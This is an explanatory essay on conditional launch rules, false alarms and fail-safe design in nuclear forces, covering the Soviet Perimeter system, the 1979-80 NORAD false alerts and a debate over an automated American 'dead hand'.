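# False alarms and conditional launch rules in nuclear and autonomous weapons

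## What is a conditional firing rule, and when does it fail safely?

A conditional firing rule releases a weapon when stated conditions hold. A sea mine with a magnetic fuse follows a simple one, exploding when a large steel hull passes overhead. Some air-defence batteries follow a longer one, which compares radar tracks with the profile of an attacking missile or aircraft. The highest-stakes rules belong to nuclear missile forces, because the United States and Russia keep missiles ready to launch on indications of an attack, before the attack lands. Machines, people or both together can carry out such a rule.

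The conditions are always signs of an attack, such as a hot exhaust plume or a dead telephone line, and these signs sometimes appear when nobody is attacking.

A bare rule for a missile force might read: fire if the satellite reports a launch, and the radar confirms it, and an authorised order arrives. With S, R and O standing for the three conditions, the same rule in logic is

FIRE = S AND R AND O

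Each condition is either true or false at a given moment. If conditions are joined by AND, a single false one prevents a launch. If they are joined by OR, a single true one is enough, so under "S OR R OR O" a satellite fault alone would cause a launch. A rule can also mix the two, as in "(S OR R) AND O", which requires an order and a warning from at least one of the two kinds of sensor. A condition can also be the absence of a signal. "No message from the capital for an hour" becomes true if an enemy destroys the capital, but also if a cable breaks. Such conditions matter for Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated retaliation according to Blair (2014), a former US missile launch officer and long-standing critic of rapid launch.

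### From sensor to weapon

Several steps link an event to the weapon's response. A sensor picks something up, a computer processes the signal, a person or machine checks the result against the condition, and a decision follows on whether the weapon fires. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the American version, using unclassified accounts written mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. Satellites look for the hot gases of a missile launch, and radars look for missiles in flight. When one sensor system indicates a possible attack, operators at NORAD, the North American command that watches for attack, hold a Missile Display Conference and investigate. If a second sensor system corroborates the first, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. NORAD then declares high or low confidence that the attack is real. High confidence leads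 to a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president and the secretary of defense.

In this chain, machines do the sensing, people do most of the checking, and one person decides. Software could do the checking instead, and a circuit could pass on the launch command with no crew in between. The rule would have the same logic but fail in different ways, because a circuit applies a condition exactly as its designers wrote it, while a person may hesitate over an odd reading or trust the screen too much.

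The president's order, the third safeguard in the formula, is a weaker check than it seems. In the few minutes available, the president knows little about the attack beyond what the satellites and radars have reported, so O tends to follow S and R. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, adds that any president will probably lack a deep understanding of the system behind the decision. He bases this concern on the many exercises he watched.

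Barrett and colleagues write the mistake as a rule. A launch in response to a typical false alarm requires three things: a false indication that reaches the Threat Assessment stage, its promotion to a Missile Attack Conference, and a decision to launch. They call the result an inadvertent attack, in which a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires in what it believes is a counterattack. In an accidental or unauthorised launch, by contrast, the safeguards fail and a weapon is launched without direction from the leaders. An inadvertent attack can happen even if every lock and code works and the crews follow their orders exactly.

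### The four outcomes

Two facts settle how any episode ends: whether the attack is real, and whether the weapon fires.

| | An attack is under way | No attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule fires the weapon** | Correct launch | False positive (false alarm) |
| **The rule does not fire** | Miss (false negative) | Correct restraint |

The same terms apply to a single link in the chain. A satellite gives a false positive when it reports a launch that never happened, and a miss when it fails to detect a real one. A sensor's false positive does not always become the rule's, because the radar or the president may still stop it. Winnefeld calls a false positive stopped this way a close call. All nuclear false alarms so far have been close calls. According to a Hudson Institute study, none has ever set off a nuclear launch.

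A missile cannot be recalled in flight, which makes the top right-hand cell of the table different from the others. The planning staff of the US National Security Council raised this point in a study from around 1960, since declassified and published by the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group. The staff valued bombers partly because commanders could recall them, and thought it "essential" to avoid launching irrecallable missiles on a false warning. President Reagan's directive NSDD 13 kept the distinction in the 1980s. The United States was to be ready to launch its recallable bombers on warning, but not to rely on launch-on-warning in an "irrevocable manner".

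"The receiving end" here means the people a mistaken launch hits, not the country whose sensors raised the false alarm. For nuclear missiles, that is the population of a country that fired nothing, and for air defences, it is the people aboard the wrong aircraft. According to the same collection, Henry Kissinger estimated at a White House meeting in December 1975 that the Minuteman force alone, the main American land-based missile, would cause 80 million Soviet casualties if launched on warning. He was describing a response to a real attack, but a false alarm could have led to the launch of the same missiles.

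### Launch on warning and launch under attack

Barrett and colleagues distinguish two launch postures by how many families of sensors must report an attack before leaders launch. In launch on warning, either satellite or radar is enough. In launch under attack, both must report the attack. In the notation above, launch on warning is "(S OR R) AND O" and launch under attack is "S AND R AND O". In both postures, leaders launch before any enemy warhead lands, rather than riding out the attack and retaliating with whatever survives. Dual phenomenology is the requirement that two sensors working on different physical principles agree. US Strategic Command uses it to set the threat level of a possible missile event, according to a Nautilus Institute essay on the command's instructions.

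These definitions are useful because other sources use the terms inconsistently. According to the National Security Archive, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" identically during the Cold War, as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Blair, however, told the Archive's editors that launch under attack required commanders with authority delegated in advance to wait for confirmation of an attack, though not for evidence of massive destruction. The editors apply "launch under attack" to a 1958 scenario in which bombs are already falling. In his own 2014 text, Blair describes launch on warning as a response to indications from satellites and ground radars, without distinguishing between one source and two.

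The same confusion over terms appears in the current policy debate. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Montoya and Kemp describe an American posture that permits launch once "multiple, independent sensors" detect an attack, and argue that "launch on warning" is a better name for it. War on the Rocks' reply, *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, cites a State Department fact sheet which states that the United States has no launch-on-warning doctrine. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, since a government can truthfully reject one label and still keep the option of launching before impact. It is therefore more useful to ask which sensors must confirm an attack and how long they have to do so.

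That answer may also change as political tensions rise. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require warnings from two sensor families in calm times but only one in a crisis. They acknowledge that this is uncertain, and that defence planners may have deliberately encouraged some of the uncertainty. If they are right, the rule requires less evidence when leaders are most inclined to believe a false reading.

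### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

A weapon is fail-safe if it is designed so that a fault leaves it unfired. It is fail-deadly if losing command or communications moves it towards firing. Under the rule "S AND R AND O", if the radar loses power, R stays false and the missile does not launch. But if O is changed to "an authorised order arrives OR the capital has been silent for an hour", a severed cable can make O true without an order and bring the missile closer to launch.

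One rule can be fail-safe for some faults and fail-deadly for others. Winnefeld proposes that a president who doubts a warning should be able to order a response that starts only some hours later, and cancel it if no warheads arrive. The extra hours would surely help prevent mistaken launches, which is his aim. But once ordered, the response goes ahead unless it is cancelled, even if the president and the command system are gone when the delay runs out. Winnefeld concedes this risk but considers it minuscule, since it requires a false warning, a launch order and the loss of the president or the command system, all at the wrong moment. He gives no figures for any of the three.

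The safe way for a machine to fail depends on what the machine does. A nuclear reactor's protection system also follows a conditional rule, shutting the reactor down (a "trip") when readings cross set limits. The design criteria in the US Code of Federal Regulations require the system to start automatically and to "fail into a safe state", or another state shown to be acceptable, if it loses power, is disconnected or is exposed to fire or extreme heat. The safe state for a reactor is normally shutdown, so designers have the protection system act when there is doubt.

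Nuclear plants can tolerate needless trips because each one keeps a plant off the grid for only about two days, as Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012) estimate in *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*. They counted 383 trips at American reactors between January 2007 and July 2012 and identified 96 that a better design or procedure might have avoided. The protection system caused 16 of these. In eight of the 16, a component failed while technicians had one channel in its tripped state for a routine test, and the combination shut the reactor down.

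Even here, both needless shutdowns and failures to shut down carry risk. *Issue 112*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), deals with a 1983 proposal to change how operators test the systems that trip, or shut down, Westinghouse reactors. The NRC expected fewer needless trips, and therefore fewer core melts that begin with one. It also expected the trip system to be slightly less available, which would make core melts that follow a failure to shut down more frequent.

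A little algebra shows how far a launch rule is from this. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the danger is real. Let F be the cost of acting when it is not, and M the cost of failing to act when it is. Acting has the lower expected cost when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose, for illustration, that a damaged core is 10,000 times as bad as two idle days. The reactor should then trip whenever the probability of real danger exceeds about 0.01 per cent. Suppose instead that killing millions of people by mistake, and probably provoking their government to launch missiles in return, is ten times as bad as failing to launch under a real attack. The threshold for launching is then about 91 per cent. A missile designer can use the same method as the reactor designer, which is to work out which state does the least harm and make faults lead there, but should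 not copy the reactor's rule of acting on doubt.

### What a missed attack would cost

The ratio in that second example is open to dispute, mostly over M. A prompt launch saves the silo-based missiles but does not stop the enemy's warheads, and a country with submarines at sea can retaliate without those missiles. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy, seems to have reasoned this way. A witness quoted by the National Security Archive recalled him telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough survived.

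Defenders of prompt launch say its value lies in discouraging an enemy from attacking in the first place. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that an ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. On that view, a force that might miss a real attack is also less able to deter one. This is a serious argument, but it supports having the ability more than using it. Analysts at the RAND Corporation took a similar position in 1975. They recommended developing the means to launch quickly for their deterrent value, but without announcing a policy or letting the missiles' survival depend on a quick launch. The weakness in their advice is that the ability won't deter an enemy who becomes sure it will go unused.

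Planners want few missed attacks and few false alarms, but with the same sensors and warning time, reducing one tends to increase the other. One reason is that each condition contains an implicit threshold. For example, an article in War on the Rocks on modernising American nuclear command ties the launch-under-attack option to "medium or high confidence" in the warning data. Requiring high confidence would exclude some false alarms, but also some real attacks that looked unclear.

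The other reason is that a second sensor needs minutes to confirm what the first has detected, which leaves leaders less time to decide. Barrett and colleagues estimate that leaders have up to half an hour to decide if the missile is intercontinental, and effectively no time if it comes from a nearby submarine. A 1981 Pentagon study considered a case in which the attacks on American command posts and communications came about 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. It found no combination of systems and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, decide and send the order. A force that requires every confirmation will fail to respond to such an attack in time, and the obvious remedy is to require fewer confirmations.

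Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents, thinks governments have asked their nuclear commands "to do the impossible". In the passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he takes the dilemma's name from Peter Feaver. The weapons must always be ready to strike on command, and must never go off by accident or without authority. Governments readily fund and train for the "always" because deterrence depends on it, but each step that speeds up the response makes errors harder to catch. China may now face the same choice. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that its new posture of launching on early warning probably lacks the two-sensor requirement. They think automated retaliation is unlikely, but expect Beijing to prefer technical fixes for false alarms to political or regulatory safeguards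 that would slow the response.

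## How would the Soviet Perimeter system have decided to launch?

Perimeter was a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their missiles. Some Russians called it *Mertvaya Ruka*, or Dead Hand. Soviet command gave very few people the authority to launch, a weakness that Perimeter addressed. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a study of the Soviet and Russian arsenals, explains that an attack on the central command post and the top leadership could have left nobody to order the launch of the surviving missiles.

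Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told American newspaper readers about the system in October 1993. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) described a test of 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. According to Blair's Russian informants, the first was a communications rocket. The General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, began the exercise by sending a radio station near Moscow a message that included part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station sent a launch order to the rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile, which left its silo for a target area in Kamchatka. The path from radio station to missile therefore worked at least once. Witnesses disagree about the earlier part of the system, which determined whether the order would be sent.

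### From activation to launch

The fullest public account of the logic comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who served for 30 years in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff and helped build Perimeter. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article for Wired, sets it out as a chain of if/then steps:

1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it lies semi-dormant.
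2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion.
3. If the sensors register one, the equipment checks whether any link to the General Staff's war room still works. If one does, and a period of perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passes with no further sign of attack, the system shuts down. The designers' reasoning was that officials able to order a counterattack must still be alive.
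4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes at once to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. That crew can send up command rockets, which broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Let A mean that an official has activated the system, N that the sensors indicate a nuclear explosion, L that at least one link to the General Staff works, and C that the crew chooses to launch. The rule is then

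FIRE = A AND N AND (NOT L) AND C

The waiting period is a weaker safeguard than it appears because it runs only while a link survives. In Thompson's version, authority passes to the crew immediately once the last link fails, leaving no time to repair a cable.

Blair describes the same two triggers, a break in communications and nuclear explosions nearby, but gives the crew a smaller role. In his version, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest is automatic. If those procedures leave the team no real choice, C drops out of the formula and the other three conditions are enough for a launch. The Independent reported in 1993 that other specialists thought Blair's theory unlikely, though by no means impossible.

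### How automatic was it?

Two Soviet insiders gave incompatible accounts of how Perimeter would launch to John Hines, an American interviewing former officials for a Pentagon study. One was General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, who spoke to Hines in December 1992. According to the notes of their conversation, published as the National Security Archive's *Document 27 Interview with Colonel General*, Korobushin described a system already in place that would launch every remaining missile without anyone having to push a button, even if all the leaders were dead. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger it.

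Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger but that it "was never realized" (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). It would have used sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. According to Surikov, the director of his institute and the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, probably by then chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Korobushin was the officer who had told Hines that an automatic system existed.

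Surikov is more believable than Korobushin on this point because he was describing the rejection of his own design, which he had little reason to invent. Korobushin was explaining why an American plan to strike at the Soviet leadership would have been futile, so he had a reason to make the system sound as formidable as possible. Neither account is firm evidence, since both come from notes rather than recordings.

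Vitalii Katayev, a Central Committee adviser on strategic arms, gave Hines a third version in June 1993. He said leaders could launch the command rockets directly when time was short, or lift a block at the centre and leave the launch to automatic triggers linked to sensors. Katayev spoke of the automatic triggers as if they existed. But when he said the equipment was operational by the early 1980s, he was answering a question about the missiles, and Surikov never denied that the missiles worked.

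Yarynich agreed with Surikov on the main point. He told Thompson that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985, and he stressed that the people in the bunker can launch but are not required to. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* also concludes that the Soviet Union apparently never deployed the automatic version. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the book's notes list only a handful of sources on Russian command and control, and Blair and Yarynich wrote most of them.

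David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* is sometimes cited on the other side. Hoffman used secret Kremlin documents for the book, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *'Dead Hand' Re-Examines The Cold War Arms Race* (2009). *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) quotes the book's description of Perimeter as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. The phrase describes only what happens after the order, so it doesn't show what would happen if no order came.

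Soviet engineers most likely built the rockets and designed an automatic trigger, and the high command insisted on keeping a crew between the trigger and the rockets. It is less clear how much protection the crew offered. Thompson pointed out to Yarynich that the person on duty would be a soldier alone underground, trained to follow checklists, with every instrument indicating that the enemy had just destroyed his country. When Thompson asked what he himself would do, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

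Little is public about the system's present state. Lowther and McGiffin cite a then-recent interview in which Viktor Yesin, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, described Perimeter as improved and functioning. Ten years earlier, Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, had told Thompson it was "just another cog in the machine". *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes its role as modest, that of a reserve communications channel whose rockets launch only on a human order from a central or reserve command centre. Yesin's remark, as Lowther and McGiffin report it, does not show whether this is still the case.

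### What else could satisfy the conditions

Each condition in the formula could be met for at least one innocent reason. Thompson asked Yarynich what would happen if a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut coincided. The table adds a few more innocent causes.

| Condition | What it is meant to detect | What else could make it true |
|---|---|---|
| **A:** an official has switched the system on | Leaders expect an attack | A false warning, or a foreign exercise that leaders mistake for preparations for war |
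| **N:** sensors indicate a nuclear explosion | An enemy warhead has landed | An earthquake (seismic sensors), a reactor accident (radiation sensors), an exploding arms depot (pressure sensors), or an accident with a Soviet warhead (all of them) |
| **NOT L:** no link to the General Staff works | The leadership is dead | A power cut, a computer fault, severed cables, or conventional bombing of communications centres |
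| **C:** the crew chooses to launch | Human judgement confirms the attack | A crew that trusts the first three conditions, or simply follows its checklist |

The second row depends on whether the rule requires light, radioactivity and overpressure together or only one of them, which the witnesses leave unclear. Korobushin's word "combination" suggests that all three are required. In that case, an earthquake would fail the test because it produces no flash or fallout, and only a nuclear explosion would pass, though it could still be an accident. Katayev listed the signals with "or" between them, which would let an earthquake pass, but he was speaking loosely and may not have meant that any one signal was enough.

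When Hines asked Korobushin about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis. This is a complete answer for peacetime, because nothing that happens to the sensors or the cables can lead to a launch while A is false. But "a crisis" may have covered a long period. Katayev, who was in the room, said that his department of the Central Committee regarded the early 1980s as a crisis, a "pre-wartime period", and kept someone on duty every night. There is no evidence that anyone left Perimeter switched on through those years, but activating it only in a crisis is a weak safeguard if officials can see a crisis as lasting for years.

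In these accounts, the rule also includes no test of who caused the explosion. A single missile from a third country, or one launched by a rogue officer, would satisfy N just as a full American attack would, but Thompson describes the command rockets as leading the destruction of the United States.

### The condition met by silence

Of the four conditions, NOT L is the hardest to make reliable. A launch order in the Soviet system carried a unique code that let the recipient check that it was genuine, but silence cannot be checked this way. The line goes silent whether the leadership is dead or a cable has been cut, and a better receiver cannot tell the two apart because it has no signal to examine.

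Designers can make false silence rarer. In Thompson's account, every link to the war room has to be dead, so a fault in one cable would not meet the condition. A rule could also require the silence to last for a set time. As an illustration, if outage lengths followed an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes, the chance of one lasting longer than *t* minutes would be e^(−*t*/10). About 22 per cent of outages would outlast a 15-minute timer, and about 0.25 per cent would outlast an hour.

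These figures apply to everyday faults. In a conventional war, an enemy may destroy several communications centres in one night, and nobody will repair them within the hour. A leader is also most likely to have switched the system on during such a war. A long timer has a drawback too, because the enemy may destroy more of the surviving missiles and command posts while it runs.

Cancelling a launch is a further problem. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes an early plan in which the supreme commander could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch by themselves if no order to stop arrived within a set period. As described, this plan did not require an explosion. It was attractive because a leader could call off the retaliation if the warning proved false. But the order to stop has to travel over a link, and a broken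 link is one of the faults the order is supposed to protect against. According to the book, those who decided on the system's deployment considered the chance that nobody would be able to stop the process, and regarded the automatic mode as potentially dangerous for that reason. Winnefeld's delayed launch order has the same weakness.

Requiring an explosion as well as a loss of communications is sensible. A power cut alone can then no longer lead to a launch, and if communications survive an explosion, living officials still make the decision. But the rule fails if one event produces both signs. A warhead that exploded by accident near a communications centre could trip the sensors and cut the lines at once, and the crew would see exactly what it had trained to see after an American strike.

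### Did Perimeter buy time?

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made false alarms less dangerous. After the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detecting an attack and the first impact. A leader with an ambiguous radar signal, or a satellite alarm like the one the Soviet Union had that year, would have felt pressure to launch before the command system was destroyed. With Perimeter, Yarynich argued, the leader could switch it on and wait. The system would stand down if the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, but if the attack was real, retaliation would follow whether or not the leader survived. Explosions on Soviet soil are also far easier to confirm than distant launches. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter's purpose was to "cool down all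 these hotheads and extremists".

The argument is sound within limits, as the earlier threshold for acting on a warning shows. When a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as a failure to launch under a real attack, the threshold is about 91 per cent. If guaranteed retaliation makes that failure only a tenth as bad, the ratio becomes a hundred to one and the threshold rises to about 99 per cent. A leader who trusts the guarantee should therefore ignore some warnings that would otherwise have justified a launch.

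Surikov thought Soviet leaders lacked that trust. He told Hines that the truly knowledgeable ones did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively, if at all, so they preferred to strike first. Korobushin disagreed about striking first, but he described a force built to launch before impact. Soviet radars would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. Even if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide, he said, there was time to retaliate, because the order took only 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. Neither man said that Perimeter made anyone more willing to wait.

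The secrecy around the system fits Yarynich's account better. Thompson found no evidence that senior Reagan officials knew about it, and George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told him he had never heard of it. The Soviet military did not even tell its own chief arms negotiator. The system could not deter Americans who didn't know it existed, but it could still reassure a Soviet leader who did. Thompson also offers a simpler reason for the secrecy, that the Soviets feared the Americans would work out how to disable the system.

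Even if Perimeter reassured leaders enough to wait rather than launch on a false warning, switching it on created another risk, because its remaining launch conditions could be met by accident. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know, but clearly higher in a crisis. Whether Perimeter reduced the overall risk depends on whether leaders without it would have launched on a false warning more often than its sensors and links would have failed together while it was switched on. Nobody has published figures for either.

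### The American counterpart

The United States also had command rockets, in the Emergency Rocket Communications System. Once someone with authority had decided on a launch, the rockets would broadcast the order if other channels had failed. American engineers developed seismic and radiation sensors that could detect nuclear explosions around the world. According to Thompson, the United States never combined these parts into a system for automatic retaliation, because it feared accidents. It relied instead on airborne crews with the authority to order a launch if command posts on the ground were gone.

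If Perimeter really is now a reserve channel that people must activate, it has come to resemble the American rockets. The American arrangement also shared some of Perimeter's logic. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders held advance authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These are the same two conditions that Perimeter used, "NOT L" and "N". But a commander has more ways than a circuit does to find out why a line is dead, and is free to wait.

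### A dead hand for the United States

Lowther, a deterrence researcher, and McGiffin, a retired colonel, think the United States may need to go further and build a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack, choose one of the responses the president had approved in advance, and direct American forces to carry it out. In a 2019 article, they argue that new weapons are shrinking the time available to detect an attack, decide and respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, for example, might arrive only six minutes after launch. They also consider three other remedies: building forces that can absorb a first strike, attacking pre-emptively based on intelligence, and placing missiles close enough to adversaries to put them under the same time pressure.

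Lowther and McGiffin described the design in more detail five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Soon after taking office, the president would review attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data and show the president the earlier choice that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would find the match and authorise the response itself. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and a human would step in if they did not. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary so. Lowther and McGiffin expect this to encourage restraint. Researchers have since examined that assumption in survey experiments on automated threats.

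Comparing the American proposal with Perimeter makes it look more cautious than it is. On Yarynich's account, Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. The American system in automatic mode would respond when it detected incoming weapons, before anything had been destroyed and with the president quite possibly alive and reachable. It is closer to an automated form of launching before impact than to a dead hand. Yarynich's best argument for Perimeter, that it was supposed to let a leader sit out a doubtful warning, therefore doesn't apply to a system that would act on the warning. Lowther and McGiffin say their approach avoids giving artificial intelligence the authority to decide. That is a fair description of manual mode. In automatic mode, however, the president would have decided in advance, possibly years earlier, how to respond to an imagined attack, and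 the software would judge whether a real one matched it.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) replies to the first article and begins by disputing its premise, arguing that warning time has not shrunk much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten a port but cannot reach the US Strategic Command headquarters in inland Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast are a real danger, but they have been one for decades.

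His other objection is that the data could be false or missing. Before a crisis, an adversary has every reason to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting begins it will attack the sensors and their networks. Software would then have to tell whether it had lost a data feed or the country had been destroyed. If its designers made it tolerant enough to disregard lost feeds, O'Brien asks, how would it do any better than the people it replaced? Perimeter had the same problem in interpreting a loss of contact with the General Staff. The requirement in the 2024 War on the Rocks article that several algorithms agree helps when one of them misreads good data, but does little when they all receive the same bad data.

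O'Brien would rather protect the people who decide whether to launch, using mobile command posts, duplicate communications and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight to stay up longer. He also mentions letters of last resort, written instructions that a missile submarine carries in case its government is destroyed. Their use also depends on silence, because the captain has to conclude from it that nobody is left to give orders. But a submarine hidden at sea can keep listening for days before anyone opens the letter.

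## Why have warning systems reported attacks that were not happening?

Perimeter's trigger, as Yarynich described it, required an explosion. An early-warning system has to report missiles while they are still in flight, on much weaker evidence, and American and Russian systems have repeatedly reported attacks that were not happening. Sometimes a sensor misread something such as sunlight on clouds or a research rocket. At other times the sensors showed nothing unusual, but the computers that relayed their data reported an attack.

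### The American ladder of response

During the alarms of 1979 and 1980, each of the three conference calls in the American warning chain brought in more senior people than the last. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes who took part. Hart and Goldwater were senators who had investigated the system for the Armed Services Committee.

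1. A **missile display conference** connected the duty officers at four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland. They compared what they were seeing until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. These calls were routine, with more than 1,500 in 1979.
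2. A **threat assessment conference** added senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It could also order first steps to help the forces survive, such as preparing aircraft for take-off.
3. A **missile attack conference** brought in the president. By October 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

The satellites set off most of this activity because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat like a rocket engine's.

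The satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which watched for missiles from submarines, sent data straight to all four posts. Other sensors, including the BMEWS radars that watched for intercontinental missiles, sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and passed on the results. An officer at SAC could therefore compare two reports of a submarine attack, one direct from the sensors and one from NORAD. For intercontinental missiles, he could check NORAD's figures against the satellite data, but he did not receive the BMEWS data directly.

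### Five alarms in eight months

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the audit office of Congress, lists five threat assessment conferences.

| Date | What the system indicated | Cause, according to GAO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A missile launched from a submarine | A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | Simulated data entered NORAD's live computer |
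| 15 March 1980 | A submarine missile that might reach the United States | A real Soviet training launch with an unusual flight path |
| 3 June 1980 | A mass attack | A faulty component in a communications computer |
| 6 June 1980 | A mass attack | The same component, during a test |

The last entry is probably wrong. A White House document from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), recorded that officers had kept the alarm from reaching a threat assessment conference. Budura's NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), lists only a missile display conference for 6 June, and Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in all. GAO made at least one other error about these events. It attributes the March alarm to the Mount Hebo radar a few lines after listing that radar as the source of the October alarm.

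William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call of 3 October. In a memo that day about the SIOP, the American plan for nuclear war, he wrote that one of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon (Odom, 1979, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*). Strictly, the Pentagon duty officer should then have started another call, NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. As Odom listened to NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

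Here the radar falsely triggered R, the radar condition. S, the satellite condition, was presumably false, since a falling rocket body has no burning engine for a satellite to detect. A fully automatic rule drops O, the president's order, so launch on warning becomes "S OR R", which that one radar would have satisfied. Requiring "S AND R" would have prevented a launch, as would requiring a minimum number of missiles.

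The cause of this alarm is less certain than it appears in the table. Two days afterwards, Odom told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that a Soviet object with a decaying orbit now seemed a less likely cause than it had at first, and that the software should have recognised such an object anyway. GAO and the senators later named such an object as the cause without saying what had settled the question.

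On 15 March the sensors correctly detected missiles launched by Soviet submarines near the Kuril Islands, but the predicted target was wrong. For a few minutes, the range of places where one of the missiles might land, its "threat fan", included part of the United States. Bomber crews went to a higher state of readiness and the president's airborne command post began to roll. Five minutes into the conference, NORAD established that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. A second sensor is less help in such a case because it would also detect a real missile. An automatic rule to fire on any launch that might reach the United States would have been triggered, while a rule that waited for the flight path to become clear would not.

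### The test data of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a huge Soviet attack, of 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The warning went automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the Pentagon's deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, wrote an explanation for President Carter, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski twelve days later (*NORAD False Alarm*, Odom 1979). Brown admitted that the NORAD staff could not tell at once that the attack was false.

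Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong, because their direct feeds from the sensors did not match NORAD's picture. Officers at NORAD began to doubt the warning after about a minute. The satellites were working and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. Brown wrote that the officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The National Security Archive gives eight minutes for NORAD's conclusion, which may refer to a more formal assessment.

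By then aircraft had begun to take off. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that ten fighters launched and that the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, left Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the defense secretary. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces also went on alert. Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews sent to their planes, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any increase in alert for nuclear forces. Brown's account is the better evidence, though it doesn't rule out local precautions. He had an interest in sounding calm, and his memo ended with reassuring points for Congress and the press, but he was secretly giving his own president a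 factual claim that others could check, and he admitted the fighter and command-post launches.

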